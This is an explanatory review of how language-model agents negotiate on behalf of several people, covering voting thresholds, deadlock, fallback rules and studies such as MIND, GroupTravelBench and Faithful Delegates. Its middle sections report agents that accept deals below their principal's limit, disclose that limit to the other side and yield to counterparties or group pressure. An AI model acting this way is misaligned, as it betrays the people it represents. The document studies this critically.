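# How language-model agents negotiate for several people at once: agreement, deadlock and fallback rules

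## Groups that decide through agents: votes, deadlock and fallbacks

A language-model agent is a program built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that can converse and act on someone's instructions. People who share a trip, a budget or a set of rules can each send an agent to settle a joint decision. The agents exchange proposals and reasons, then vote. If they run out of time without agreeing, a fallback rule determines what happens to the people they represent.

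In *MIND* (2026), a study of simulated travellers by Do, Yoon and Jung, three friends on a trip must choose a price range for restaurants. Two would like moderate prices and the third wants to keep to a budget. Each friend is a member, a person whose wishes count in the group's decision, and each agent speaks and votes for one member. One agent, the proposer, puts forward a value, here "Moderate". The other agents vote to agree or disagree and give a short reason. If the proposal fails, the proposer can keep or revise it for another round, up to a limit of three rounds. This exchange of proposals, reasons and votes is called deliberation. A decision that passes the group's vote within the allowed rounds is a voluntary agreement.

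The friends' agents did not reach an agreement. In the last round, the proposer still offered moderate prices, one agent agreed, and the other held out for budget restaurants. Do and colleagues recorded this two-to-one vote as a failed negotiation. A group is in deadlock when the rounds end and no proposal has passed. A fallback is the rule or payoff that then applies. In this study, the fallback gives each unsettled item to the member who cares most about it, on a scale of 1 to 10. The friend who wanted budget prices had a score of 8 and the other two had 7, so the rule would let the friend in the minority decide.

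### Which votes pass

Two yes votes out of three pass a proposal only if they meet the passing threshold, the number or share of members who must say yes. Do and colleagues describe their rule as a majority vote, which two out of three satisfies, but they instruct the proposer to aim for at least 75% agreement, which in a group of three means everyone. The logged failure fits the 75% figure. It would also fit a majority vote that excluded the proposer, since one yes out of two is not more than half, though the "2 vs 1" in the log does include the proposer.

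A simple majority takes more than half of the members. Unanimity takes all of them, which gives every member a veto. In very small groups these rules behave less smoothly than their names suggest:

| Members | Yes votes for a majority | Yes votes for 75% or more | Yes votes for unanimity | Possible tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1–1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2–2 |

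In a group of two, majority and unanimity are the same rule, because one refusal produces a tie and a tie is not a majority. In a group of three, a majority can overrule one dissenter, and a tie is impossible if everyone votes. A group of four can split two against two, and the proposal then fails unless the group has agreed on a tie-breaker, such as a casting vote for the proposer. A 75% threshold requires unanimity in a group of two or three, but in a group of four it requires three votes, the same as an ordinary majority.

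Suppose each member says yes to a given proposal with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Under majority rule, the proposal passes 49% of the time in a group of two, 78% in a group of three and 65% in a group of four. Under unanimity, the figures are 49%, 34% and 24%. Real votes are not independent, since agents respond to one another and revise their proposals. But a comparison between group sizes is always partly a comparison between voting thresholds, and a deadlock rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

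### What follows a deadlock

Some fallbacks leave the group with no deal, and everyone keeps what they had. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a game with this fallback, played by 243 people in groups of three. Each player holds coloured chips whose values only that player knows. On each turn, one player offers a swap, say seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accept or decline. A swap needs only one partner, so it goes ahead if either player accepts, and a random draw picks the partner if both do. If both decline, no chips change hands and the next player makes an offer. The game has nine turns in all.

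A party has no reason to accept a deal that is worth less to it than the no-deal fallback. For example, a player whose chips are worth $10 to them would not trade them for a bundle worth $9. A party's acceptance threshold is the lowest score at which it will accept a deal, and a feasible deal meets the threshold of everyone whose consent is needed. Sometimes no feasible deal exists, and deadlock is then the correct result. An agent that avoids deadlock by accepting a deal below its member's threshold makes that member worse off.

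A forced fallback instead picks an outcome for the group, through a rule or through a third party with the power to decide. The restaurant case is an example. Many joint decisions more or less require something like it because they have no natural "no deal" outcome. For example, a family travelling together has to leave at some hour, even if its members can't agree on one.

Forced fallbacks remove the floor and also change which proposals are worth accepting, because each member must now compare a proposal with the rule's likely outcome. If the budget-minded friend knew the rule and suspected that the other two cared less, the friend's best course would be to refuse in every round. If the other two knew the same, they would have reason to concede early or look for a compromise. In *MIND*, each agent sees only its own member's score, so neither side could be certain. Where members report their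 own scores, a rule that favors the highest score gives them a reason to exaggerate.

This makes deadlock rates hard to compare across studies without knowing the fallback rule. A 10% rate under a no-deal fallback means a tenth of the questions stay as they were. Under a forced fallback, every question gets an answer, but a tenth of the answers come from something other than the group's vote.

### One agent each, or one assistant for everyone

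An AI system can also help a group without representing any one member. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a framework by the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch, in which AI may sit in front of a party, beside it, behind it, or between the parties. An agent in front bargains on behalf of the person or organisation it represents. A system in between serves all sides at once, which is quite a different design problem.

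*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalises that shared role. Each user has a separate measure of how good an outcome is, and the assistant looks for the action with the highest weighted sum of these measures. The assistant is given the weights, along with hard limits on whose instructions take precedence and who may learn what. The paper tests 26 models. In one task, the assistant had to collect several people's availability and book a meeting. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases; failures included meetings that clashed with someone's stated schedule. Larger groups lowered the success rate and took more turns. In a separate task, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out users' instructions with 86% accuracy when the instructions were compatible and 62% when they competed.

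In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), by Cheng, Hu and colleagues, one assistant plans a trip in a group chat with two to six simulated travellers, who mostly don't reveal their preferences until it asks. When preferences conflict, the assistant can ask a particular traveller to compromise or split the group for part of the trip. Cheng and colleagues score group utility and fairness separately. Group utility is the average of the travellers' scores minus a penalty for any splitting, and fairness is the lowest individual score as a percentage of the highest. For example, a plan that three travellers score at 10, 10 and 2 has a slightly higher average than one they all score at 7, but its fairness is 20% rather than 100%. Every model produced a physically workable itinerary in fewer than 12% of tasks. That figure mostly reflects the difficulty of getting transport, lodging, schedules and costs right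 all at once, so it is weak evidence about conflict between travellers.

In both benchmarks, the assistant makes the trade-off, and it fails by producing a lopsided or unworkable plan. Neither benchmark has a deadlock in the sense used above, because the travellers and colleagues do not vote through separate agents.

There is some evidence that groups do better with a single shared agent. For *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users had everyday tasks, such as managing a shared budget or placing a group food order. In all four, group outcomes were worse when each user delegated to a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and one of the problems observed was stalling as teams grew. However, a single assistant is not always available. Everyone has to trust it with private information and accept its judgement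 about whose wishes should give way, and people who expect to disagree may prefer a representative of their own. The main subject here is groups with one agent per member, because that is the arrangement in which agreement can fail.

### Where agents already act for people

People already use agents to deal with other people, mostly one counterparty at a time. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, list several examples: Pine AI, where Li works, handles phone disputes over bills and subscriptions; Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices and availability; and voice agents from Qwen and Honor telephone restaurants for consumers. Products in which several people's agents meet are newer. Paliskara and colleagues point to a DoorDash tool that lets several agents fill one group cart, Slack channels that a team shares with its agents, and OpenAI's "dots", which give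 each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 of the company's employees bought and sold real belongings, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without any employee approving a deal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for staff in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's own ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The book market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An agent voting on someone's holiday after a short briefing would presumably have the same problem.

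### Why fewer deadlocks can still mean worse decisions

An agent can avoid deadlock by giving up what its member wanted, so a low deadlock rate alone does not show that the agents succeeded. If every agent voted yes to the first proposal, no group would ever deadlock, but whoever proposed first would make every decision.

An agent can reach more deals and still serve its principal (the person it acts for) worse. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested two-party bargaining, with agents negotiating refunds, bills and sales against a scripted counterparty. A simple program that always takes the first offer reached a deal in 100% of scenarios, but in 99% of them the terms were worse than the limit its principal had set. A more careful program reached a deal in only 82% of scenarios, but in 92% it achieved the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, confidentiality and staying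 within its authority. Part of the gap in deal rates is deliberate, because a tenth of the scenarios have no acceptable deal and the agent should walk away.

Across the 17 language models that Liu tested, 48% of 13,755 agreements breached at least one of those duties, though a breach did not necessarily mean a bad bargain. Agents accepted deals below the principal's limit in 1% to 26% of episodes, depending on the model. More often, they told the other side what the limit was, and the scripted counterparty then offered exactly that amount. Models that closed more deals also tended to serve their principals better overall, so the agreement rate is some indication of how well a model serves its principals, but a much weaker indication of whether any particular agreement does.

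Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, scores an agent by the share of the available value it captures for its user. If a seller would go as low as $80 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a buyer's agent that settles at $100 scores 0 and one that settles at $80 scores 1. The four models tested closed almost every sale, but their scores as buyers clustered at or near 0. They did better at booking meetings, but still averaged below 0.5. Newer models may bargain harder.

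Li and Shi argue that agents concede so easily because training on human ratings teaches models to defer to whoever is speaking to them, which is helpful when the speaker is the user but harmful when it is the other side. In one of their examples, an agent selling a used car is told "Take $11,500 or I walk" and accepts, although the owner's minimum was $12,000. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) likewise describes agents that prefer agreement even when the result is bad for the person they represent, disclose information too early and accommodate the other side too much.

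Readiness to trade can also benefit a group. In the chip game, Zhu and colleagues gave players an AI advisor, an AI coach or a delegate that could act for them, and only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The researchers could measure these gains because the players' chips had known values. Gains are harder to measure outside the laboratory, and members may not notice a poor result themselves. In *Project Deal*, people whose agents ran on a weaker model sold for less and paid more, yet rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs.

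The same caution applies to the travel groups in *MIND*. Redesigning the agents raised voluntary agreement from 82.7% to 93.2% of items, but the share of members' original preferences that survived into the final decisions fell from 25.8% to 23.9%. Satisfaction weighted by how much members cared still rose.

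## Groups of two, three and four travellers: the MIND experiment

Do and colleagues ran their travel negotiation with two, three and four agents, and agreement became rarer as the group grew. They compared a baseline of plain debate with their own framework, MIND (Multi-agent Inference for Negotiation Dialogue). In the plain debate, pairs of agents failed to agree on about one item in nine, while groups of four failed on more than one in three. MIND reduced deadlock at every group size. It is unclear what vote a proposal needed to pass and how many negotiations each figure is based on. MIND's agents also had instructions to give way in many situations, which affects how their agreements should be interpreted.

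### How the negotiation works

Each agent represents a persona, a simulated traveller with preferences about many items, such as restaurant prices or the accommodation's house rules. Each traveller has a score from 1 to 10 for how much they care about each item, which Do and colleagues call willingness, or w. They formed groups whose members disagreed on at least three items, so every group had something to negotiate. Each agent has access to the route, trip length, total budget and its own traveller's preferences, but not to the other travellers' preferences.

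In MIND, the willingness score also sets the agent's tone and how readily it compromises. An agent with a score of 9 or 10 is instructed to sound urgent and not to compromise. At 7 or 8 it is firm and compromises only if necessary, at 4 to 6 it is polite and ready to accommodate, and at 1 to 3 it goes along with the majority. Agents may never state the number.

The group negotiates one item at a time. Every agent begins by proposing exactly what its traveller prefers, and the program picks one of these proposals at random. Up to three rounds of voting follow. In each round, a voter estimates how much the proposer cares by looking at the wording: "must" and "essential" suggest a score of 9 or 10, while "prefer" and "nice to have" suggest 1 to 4. The voter compares this estimate with its own traveller's score and chooses a strategy:

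- **Accept**, if the proposal already amounts to what its traveller wanted.
- **Yield**, if the proposer seems to care more. The agent votes yes.
- **Compromise**, if both seem to care about equally. The agent votes no and suggests a value in between.
- **Push**, if its own traveller cares much more. The agent votes no and repeats its traveller's preferred value.

If the proposal fails, the proposer can keep it, adopt a dissenter's value or pick a middle value from a fixed list. The instructions require it to change the proposal when more than half of the group disagrees, unless its traveller's score is 10. They also describe clinging to an unpopular proposal as "a failure of intelligence".

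Two of the published negotiations illustrate the procedure. In one, the proposer had no real preference about restaurant ambience (a score of 2), and both voters wanted somewhere casual (6 each). The proposer switched to "casual" in the second round and everyone agreed. In the other, the proposer wanted restaurants rated 4.0 or higher (5), and both voters preferred a minimum of 3.5 (4 each). The voters guessed that the proposer's score was 7, so their instructions called for them to yield. Instead they held out for a compromise, and the proposer gave in in the third round. The model evidently treats the rules only as strong advice.

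The baseline has the same three rounds, and its agents also vote to agree or disagree. They get no instructions about tone or about yielding to people who care more, and they may not mention how strongly a traveller feels. A baseline agent may accept a proposal that seems a reasonable compromise within the budget, and a baseline proposer may keep a proposal that it thinks is best for most of the group. MIND's agents signal how much they care, estimate how much others care, and are told to act on the difference. Because MIND makes these changes together, comparing it with the baseline cannot show which of them made agreement more likely.

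All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. A session with three agents cost about two cents.

### Results by group size

Do and colleagues measure agreement with the Debate Ratio, the share of items that a group settled by vote within the three rounds. The remaining items are deadlocks.

| Agents | Baseline: settled by vote | Baseline: deadlock | MIND: settled by vote | MIND: deadlock |
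|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 17.3% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 35.5% | 88.4% | 11.6% |

In the baseline, a third agent raised the deadlock rate by 6.5 percentage points and a fourth raised it by another 18.2. In MIND, the increases were 2.9 and 4.8 points. In relative terms, however, deadlock grew almost as much in MIND. Going from two agents to four multiplied the rate by 3.0, compared with 3.3 in the baseline. MIND removed between 61% and 67% of the baseline's deadlocks at each group size, which suggests that it reduces deadlock by a roughly constant proportion rather than solving the problem of larger groups. If the pattern continued, groups of five or six would have a serious deadlock problem under either design.

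Results on the other measures were mixed. Fidelity, the share of original preferences that survive into the final decisions, was slightly lower in MIND than in the baseline. The fairness score did not change, although Do and colleagues describe the result in their abstract as "persuasive and equitable consensus". The clearest gain was a 20.5% improvement in High-w Hit, which tracks whether the items that travellers care about most turn out as they wished.

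More agreement came with lower Fidelity. One likely reason is that agents can compromise on a value that nobody asked for. Suppose one traveller wants to leave in the morning and another in the evening, and their agents settle on the afternoon. Both may find the afternoon tolerable, but neither gets their original preference. When the fallback decides, at least one traveller gets exactly what they wanted.

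The Fidelity scores suggest that such compromises were common. In a group of three, any decision that matches one traveller's original choice preserves at least a third of the group's preferences on that item. If Fidelity counts only exact matches, the baseline's average of 25.8% means that more than a fifth of its decisions matched nobody's original choice, and MIND's 23.9% means that more than a quarter of its decisions did.

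That calculation assumes that the Fidelity scores come from groups of three, and the overall Debate Ratios support this. They are 82.71% for the baseline and 93.18% for MIND, the same as the three-agent figures after rounding. A simple average of the three group sizes would give 78.8% for the baseline and 92.6% for MIND. No other weighting gives both overall figures, because groups of two would have to count 2.8 times as much as groups of four in the baseline but about 1.7 times as much in MIND. Unless the mix of group sizes differed between the two designs, the headline results describe groups of three, and it is unknown whether Fidelity also fell in groups of two or four.

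### How firm the size effect is

Do and colleagues report 201 test cases but not how many there were for each group size. The headline percentages do not match whole numbers of cases, since 166 out of 201 is 82.59% and 167 is 83.08%. They are probably percentages of items, and each case has several, but the number of items is not reported either.

As a rough check, the table shows the changes in the deadlock rate with approximate 95% confidence intervals. The intervals assume that the cases were split evenly, with 67 for each group size, and that each case is an independent observation. If an interval includes zero, chance could explain the difference.

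| Comparison | Change in deadlock rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, from 2 agents to 3 | +6.5 | −5.2 to +18.2 |
| Baseline, from 3 agents to 4 | +18.2 | +3.6 to +32.8 |
| Baseline, from 2 agents to 4 | +24.7 | +11.0 to +38.4 |
| MIND, from 2 agents to 3 | +2.9 | −4.7 to +10.5 |
| MIND, from 3 agents to 4 | +4.8 | −5.0 to +14.6 |
| MIND, from 2 agents to 4 | +7.7 | −1.3 to +16.7 |
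| 2 agents, from baseline to MIND | −6.9 | −15.7 to +1.9 |
| 3 agents, from baseline to MIND | −10.5 | −21.4 to +0.4 |
| 4 agents, from baseline to MIND | −23.9 | −37.7 to −10.1 |

On these assumptions, only three differences in deadlock rate are unlikely to be noise: the baseline's groups of four deadlocked more often than its pairs, its groups of three and MIND's groups of four. The rise in deadlock from two agents to three could be noise in both designs, and so could the whole upward trend in MIND.

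The assumptions are probably too strict. If each case contributed three independent items, there would be 201 observations for each size, and MIND's advantage would be clear at every size, as would the difference between its pairs and its groups of four. But the interval for the baseline's rise from two agents to three would still just include zero (−0.3 to +13.3 points). Items from the same group are not really independent, because they share the same travellers and budget, so the truth probably lies between the two calculations. Running both designs on the same groups would also make the comparison between them more precise. The evidence that four agents deadlock more than two is good for the plain debate and suggestive for MIND, but the effect of adding only a third agent is uncertain.

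The voting rule also complicates the comparison. Under either reading of the ambiguous threshold, groups of two and three needed every agent's vote, but groups of four needed only three votes.

The fourth agent therefore made the vote easier to win, because a group of four, unlike a group of three, could overrule a single holdout. If voters had been equally willing to accept a proposal at both sizes, groups of four would have deadlocked less often than groups of three. In the baseline, they instead deadlocked twice as often. The voting rule cannot explain that increase and probably made it smaller, so the deadlock rate for four agents would presumably have been higher than 35.5% under strict unanimity.

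Voters in the larger groups must have been harder to satisfy, possibly because those groups were more divided to begin with. Each group had to have at least three contested items, but it could have more. Two travellers form one pair that can disagree, three form three pairs and four form six, so a larger group has more opportunities for conflict even if its members are no more stubborn. In the simulated groups of *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 conflicts in easy tasks, most of which involved two or three travellers, and 14.5 in hard tasks, all of which involved five or six. The hard trips were also longer and covered more cities, so group size accounts for only part of that gap.

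In the same benchmark, Cheng and colleagues let group members inherit some of each other's preferences, because friends and families often share tastes, and 77.4% of the groups had at least one conflict. Food was the most common source of conflict. Every group in MIND, by contrast, had at least three contested items, so its deadlock rates apply to people who are known to disagree. An ordinary group of friends would presumably have fewer deadlocks over a whole trip.

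### Why the agents vote this way

Do and colleagues chose to hold a vote in each round because of the results in an earlier paper, *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared seven ways for a group of agents to reach an answer and found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks. The tasks had correct answers, as in murder mysteries and reading comprehension, and the agents did not represent anyone. Voting is not necessarily as useful when agents represent travellers who want different things, such as a cheap restaurant or an expensive one.

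The word "voting" also means different things in the two studies. Kaesberg and colleagues call a protocol voting if the agents choose among several answers, and consensus if they work on a single answer until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agree. MIND's agents vote on one proposal and revise it until enough of them accept, so MIND is a consensus protocol by these definitions. The 13.2% figure is an advantage over consensus protocols, so it only weakly supports MIND's design.

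In the earlier experiment, groups failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases under approval voting, where each agent can vote for as many answers as it likes. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this to agreeableness, because the agents often voted for every answer and the answers tied. Agreeableness can therefore prevent a decision when there are several options, even though it produces quick agreement when agents negotiate over a single proposal.

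### Whether agents can tell what others care about

MIND depends on voters judging correctly how much a proposer cares. Do and colleagues report that voters did this with 90.2% accuracy. The task was fairly easy, however, because the instructions told agents with a score of 9 or 10 to sound strict, and told voters that strict language means a score of 9 or 10. The result therefore shows that voters can follow these instructions, but not that they can work out what another person wants.

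Agents do much worse without such a code. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated employment offers and supplier contracts with five issues each. Each agent received a private table showing how many points it would earn for each outcome. After 160 negotiations, the researchers asked a model in the position of one negotiator which issue mattered most to the other side. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The accuracy figure for agents with the code measures a different task, judging the strength of a single preference. But the gap between the two figures is large, and identifying the most important issue is closer to what agents would face if different people had set them up independently.

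Tone had only a small effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues rewrote one side's messages without changing the offers, accuracy was 52.5% for an assertive style and 47.2% for an accommodating one. The reader's own interests mattered more. Given the same transcript, a reader with a stake of its own was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched those of the person it was reading about, but only 51.6% when they were the reverse. The model apparently filled gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. These results all come from one model, so others may differ.

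In MIND, an agent that misjudges a proposer's score will yield when it should hold out, or hold out when it should yield. In the published negotiation over restaurant ratings, both voters estimated a proposer's score as 7 when it was 5. Outside the experiment, people could exaggerate through tone, as they could exaggerate their scores under the fallback. Agents that followed MIND's rules would keep yielding to an agent that sounded strict about everything.

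Li and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate can be poor evidence of mutual understanding. Their pairs reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, almost the same rate as MIND's pairs. But only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. Each negotiation included one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, yet 76.6% of the deals did not include that outcome. Choosing at random among the packages acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue. The people concerned could not have seen the problem from the transcripts, because the conversations were polite and ended in agreement.

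### How voluntary the agreements are

Every agreement in MIND passes a vote, but the agents' instructions largely settle many of the votes in advance. An agent with a low or middling score must yield when others sound firmer, and only an agent with a score of 9 or 10 may block a consensus. If a voter concludes that the proposer cares more, the instructions class a vote for its own traveller's preference as a logical error.

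Orders to yield can be reasonable. Someone who hardly cares about a restaurant's ambience might tell their agent to let the others choose, and everyone can be better off when a group divides up its decisions this way. The problem here is that the travellers did not give these orders. Do and colleagues wrote one policy for all the agents, which told each agent to maximise the group's satisfaction and not only its own traveller's. In a real group, each person would decide how accommodating their agent should be, and some would choose not to be accommodating at all.

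Yielding to whoever cares more also resembles the fallback, which gives the item to whoever cares most. Some of MIND's additional agreements may therefore have the same outcome that a deadlock would have produced. For those items, a higher Debate Ratio reflects only a change in how the group reached the outcome.

MIND does not limit how often one traveller can lose out. In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng and colleagues limited each simulated traveller to two compromises so that the assistant could not resolve every conflict by asking the same amenable person to yield. In MIND, a traveller with low scores throughout could give way on every contested item, and the Debate Ratio would count each concession as a success.

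*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) gives more direct evidence that instructions can make models appear to agree. Groups of two and three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Before each reply, a model received friendly instructions (seek common ground, and concede when the other side has a point), hostile ones (test every position, and do not agree without a substantive reason) or none. Depending on which models took part, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones.

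In more than 92% of comparisons, a model gave the same answer to the survey questions at the end of the discussion as at the beginning. Qian's groups did not have to reach a decision, so these rates don't directly measure deadlock. They do show that instructions about manner can shift expressed agreement by 60 to 80 points while the models' own answers hardly change. MIND's improvements of 7 to 24 points are well within the range that a change of wording might produce.

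In that experiment, groups of two and groups of three also expressed similar levels of agreement when the same models took part. This is consistent with MIND, where the difference between two and three agents was uncertain, and suggests that adding a third agent does little harm when nothing depends on the outcome. The mix of models mattered more than group size. In groups of three with no instructions about tone, 92% of replies expressed strong agreement when all three members were copies of one model, compared with 65% when they came from three different developers. Every agent in MIND ran on the same model, but people who bring their own agents to a negotiation will often use different models, and those agents may agree less readily.

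Do and colleagues also asked a language model to compare transcripts from the two designs, and it chose MIND in 68.3% of cases overall. The judge was told to consider whether the conversation sounded natural and whether strongly held views prevailed. MIND's instructions include much the same goals, so we would expect it to have some advantage. The template for these comparisons includes a version label for each transcript. If the labels named the two designs, the comparisons were not blind.

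### Three travellers with more or less to argue about

MIND varied the size of the group and always included conflict. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, July 2026) kept the group at three travellers and varied how much their wishes conflicted. In its meetings, agents with distinct personas plan a one-day tour. An agent can search the web, ask another agent a question or propose a complete itinerary with stops, times and costs. The other agents then vote, and a proposal accepted by a majority becomes the group's current plan.

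After a majority adopts a plan, agents can still propose alternatives. The group reaches consensus, which ends the meeting, only when all members, one after another, declare themselves satisfied with the current plan. If the group uses up its 100 turns first, the current plan stands. A deadlock is therefore milder than in MIND, since the group usually still has a plan that passed a vote.

Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict. All agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. In aligned groups, the travellers wanted similar things. In mixed groups, their preferences partly overlapped and conflicted moderately. In conflicting groups, at least one traveller had to give something up. After each meeting, a language model playing each traveller rated the final itinerary from 1 to 10. The victim rate is the share of travellers whose rating was 4 or lower.

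| | Aligned | Mixed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Average proposals | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Meetings that reached consensus | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.93 | 8.39 | 7.13 |
| Victim rate | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

Conflict more than doubled the length of the meetings but rarely prevented agreement. Only three of the 50 conflicting groups failed to reach consensus, which could be chance. The effect on the travellers was much clearer, with a victim rate that corresponds to one dissatisfied traveller out of 150 in the aligned groups, two in the mixed groups and 17 in the conflicting groups. The three failed meetings involved only nine travellers, so at least eight of those 17 were in groups that reached consensus, and a study that recorded only the consensus rate would have missed them.

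This happened even though the instructions were almost the opposite of MIND's. Kikuta told agents not to accept proposals out of politeness, and not to declare themselves satisfied just because the others had or because the discussion was going in circles. In one meeting, the other two agents repeatedly rejected proposals from an agent called Elena. One of them eventually urged her to wrap up, and she gave in. She rated the final plan 3. So agents can give in to social pressure even when told to resist it, and MIND's instructions add to that pressure.

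Another meeting had a better outcome. After the group had twice rejected proposals from an agent called Noah, a third agent, Leila, proposed an itinerary on his behalf that included what he wanted. This kind of mediation needs at least three parties, so a pair cannot use it. It is also easier when a proposal covers the whole trip, because an agent can then concede on one stop in return for another. MIND's agents settle each item separately, so they cannot make such trades.

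Kikuta also tested the effect of speaking order by running each meeting three times, rotating the agents through the speaking positions. Position had no significant effect in the aligned groups. In the mixed and conflicting groups, the others accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Later speakers had heard objections and seen votes, and most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for their views. MIND starts from the less promising position because its opening proposals reflect only what one traveller wants, and it uses one of its three rounds to test such a proposal.

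The choice of model affected consensus more than the level of conflict did. In a separate test with 50 groups of three and moderate conflict, all the groups using Qwen3.5-9B reached consensus, in an average of 12.8 turns. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, only 80% did, and the meetings averaged 34.5 turns. The OpenAI model made almost no technical errors, so its agents were presumably harder to satisfy. With the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, 58% of groups reached consensus, but many of the failures came from confusion, such as agents repeating themselves or referring to a plan that did not exist. The consensus rate alone therefore does not show whether a deadlock came from an agent defending its traveller or from a confused agent.

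Kikuta also tested larger groups, and the results look quite different from MIND's. With Qwen3.5-9B, the consensus rate was 100% for groups of three and five and 96% for groups of ten, but larger groups had longer meetings. Meetings took an average of 12.8 turns with three agents, 25.4 with five and 68.6 with ten, so the number of turns per agent rose from about four to about seven. The models had to process 23 times as much text with ten agents as with three.

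Time limits probably explain much of the difference. Kikuta's groups had up to 100 turns, and the conflicting groups of three needed an average of 6.5 proposals to finish, though each proposal covered a whole day rather than a single item. MIND's groups had three rounds per item, regardless of group size. If larger groups mainly need longer to agree, a fixed limit of three rounds will leave some deadlocked that would have agreed later, and this may account for part of the rise from 10.8% to 35.5% in MIND's baseline.

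## What happens to the items nobody could settle

When *MIND*'s agents cannot settle an item, the forced fallback adopts the wish of the member with the highest willingness score (w). Do and colleagues chose this rule "to prevent the collapse of overall group utility", but it can result in the worse option by their own measure of utility.

### One deadlock under five rules

In the deadlock over restaurant prices, the rule picks Budget because the friend who wanted it had a w of 8, while the two who wanted Moderate each had a w of 7.

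Do and colleagues measure a group's satisfaction by adding up the w of every member whose original wish matches the decision. For a single item, this is

S = Σ wᵢ × 1(vᵢ = V)

where vᵢ is what member i wanted, V is the decision, and the last factor is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Budget scores 8 and Moderate scores 7 + 7 = 14, so the fallback gives up 43% of the satisfaction that was available. Other fallbacks would have treated the same three friends differently:

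| Fallback | Outcome | Satisfaction | Chance that the third friend gets Budget by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest w | Budget | 8 | 100% |
| Simple majority | Moderate | 14 | 0% |
| Weighted sum (the option with the largest total w) | Moderate | 14 | 0% |
| A random member's choice | Moderate two times in three, otherwise Budget | 12 on average | 33% |
| No deal | No shared price range | 0 | 0% |

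No deal scores zero because the measure counts only exact matches. Real friends could eat separately, and might prefer that to either option.

The highest-w rule and the weighted sum always agree when two people want different things, because each option has one supporter. In a group of three, they can differ only when two members want the same thing. The highest-w rule can lose more satisfaction in larger groups. In a group of four, it would choose the option wanted by one member with a score of 10 over the option wanted by three members with scores of 9, for a total satisfaction of 10 instead of 27. Larger groups also deadlock more often, so they rely on this fallback the most.

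The passing threshold matters too. If it lets one member block the other two, the highest-w rule can then hand that member the decision.

The rule can still reasonably be defended because it keeps the largest individual loss as small as possible. On this measure, a member whose wish fails loses their whole w, so the largest loss is 8 under Moderate and 7 under Budget. The rule can protect an essential need. In another of the published negotiations, a traveller with a w of 10 insisted on non-smoking accommodation for health reasons. If the other two had wanted smoking rooms with a w of 6 each, both simple majority and the weighted sum (12 to 10) would have overruled that traveller.

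A score of 8 against two 7s is a much weaker case. An 8 was also too low to justify blocking a consensus under MIND's instructions, so the fallback rewarded an agent for breaking them.

Do and colleagues don't explain how the rule breaks ties, and ties could be common. They selected groups by looking for conflicts in which members' scores were 6, 7 or 8. If each value were equally likely, at least two members would share the top score in 33% of pairs, 44% of groups of three and 56% of groups of four. Some ties would be harmless because the tied members want the same thing, but in a pair that disagrees, every tie leaves the item undecided.

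The published results also raise some doubt about whether the fallback worked as described. It should give a top-scoring member their wish every time. Among items settled by vote, top-scoring members got their wish 26.5% of the time in the baseline and 34.7% in MIND. If the fallback worked as described, they would have got it on 39.2% of all items in the baseline and 39.1% in MIND, doing equally well under either design. But Do and colleagues report a High-w Hit of only about 29% for the baseline and 35% for MIND. If that measure covers all items, top-scoring members got their wish on only about 41% of the deadlocked ones, and the fallback did not work as described. Do and colleagues give no formula for High-w Hit, so it may cover only some of the items.

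### Why a member would hold out

The published prompts never mention the fallback. The baseline agents are told that they have up to three rounds, but not what happens afterwards. They also can't influence the scores, which the researchers assigned in advance. MIND's deadlock rates therefore come from agents that had no reason to aim for a deadlock. People who used such a system regularly would learn the fallback rule and could tell their agents about it.

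Suppose three agents know the rule and their own scores, and expect each of the others' scores to be 6, 7 or 8 with equal probability. An agent with an 8 cannot lose to a higher score and has a 44% chance of being alone at the top, so it has little reason to concede anything. An agent with a 7 has an 11% chance of being alone at the top, and an agent with a 6 has none, so agents with these scores should accept most compromises that their members could tolerate. Knowing the rule would make some agents more flexible, but the agent with the most to gain from deadlock could still cause it by refusing to compromise.

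If members report their own scores, a higher score can only move the decision in that member's favour, so reporting 10 is never worse than reporting the true score. Once everyone reports 10, the scores contain no information and the tie-breaker decides every item.

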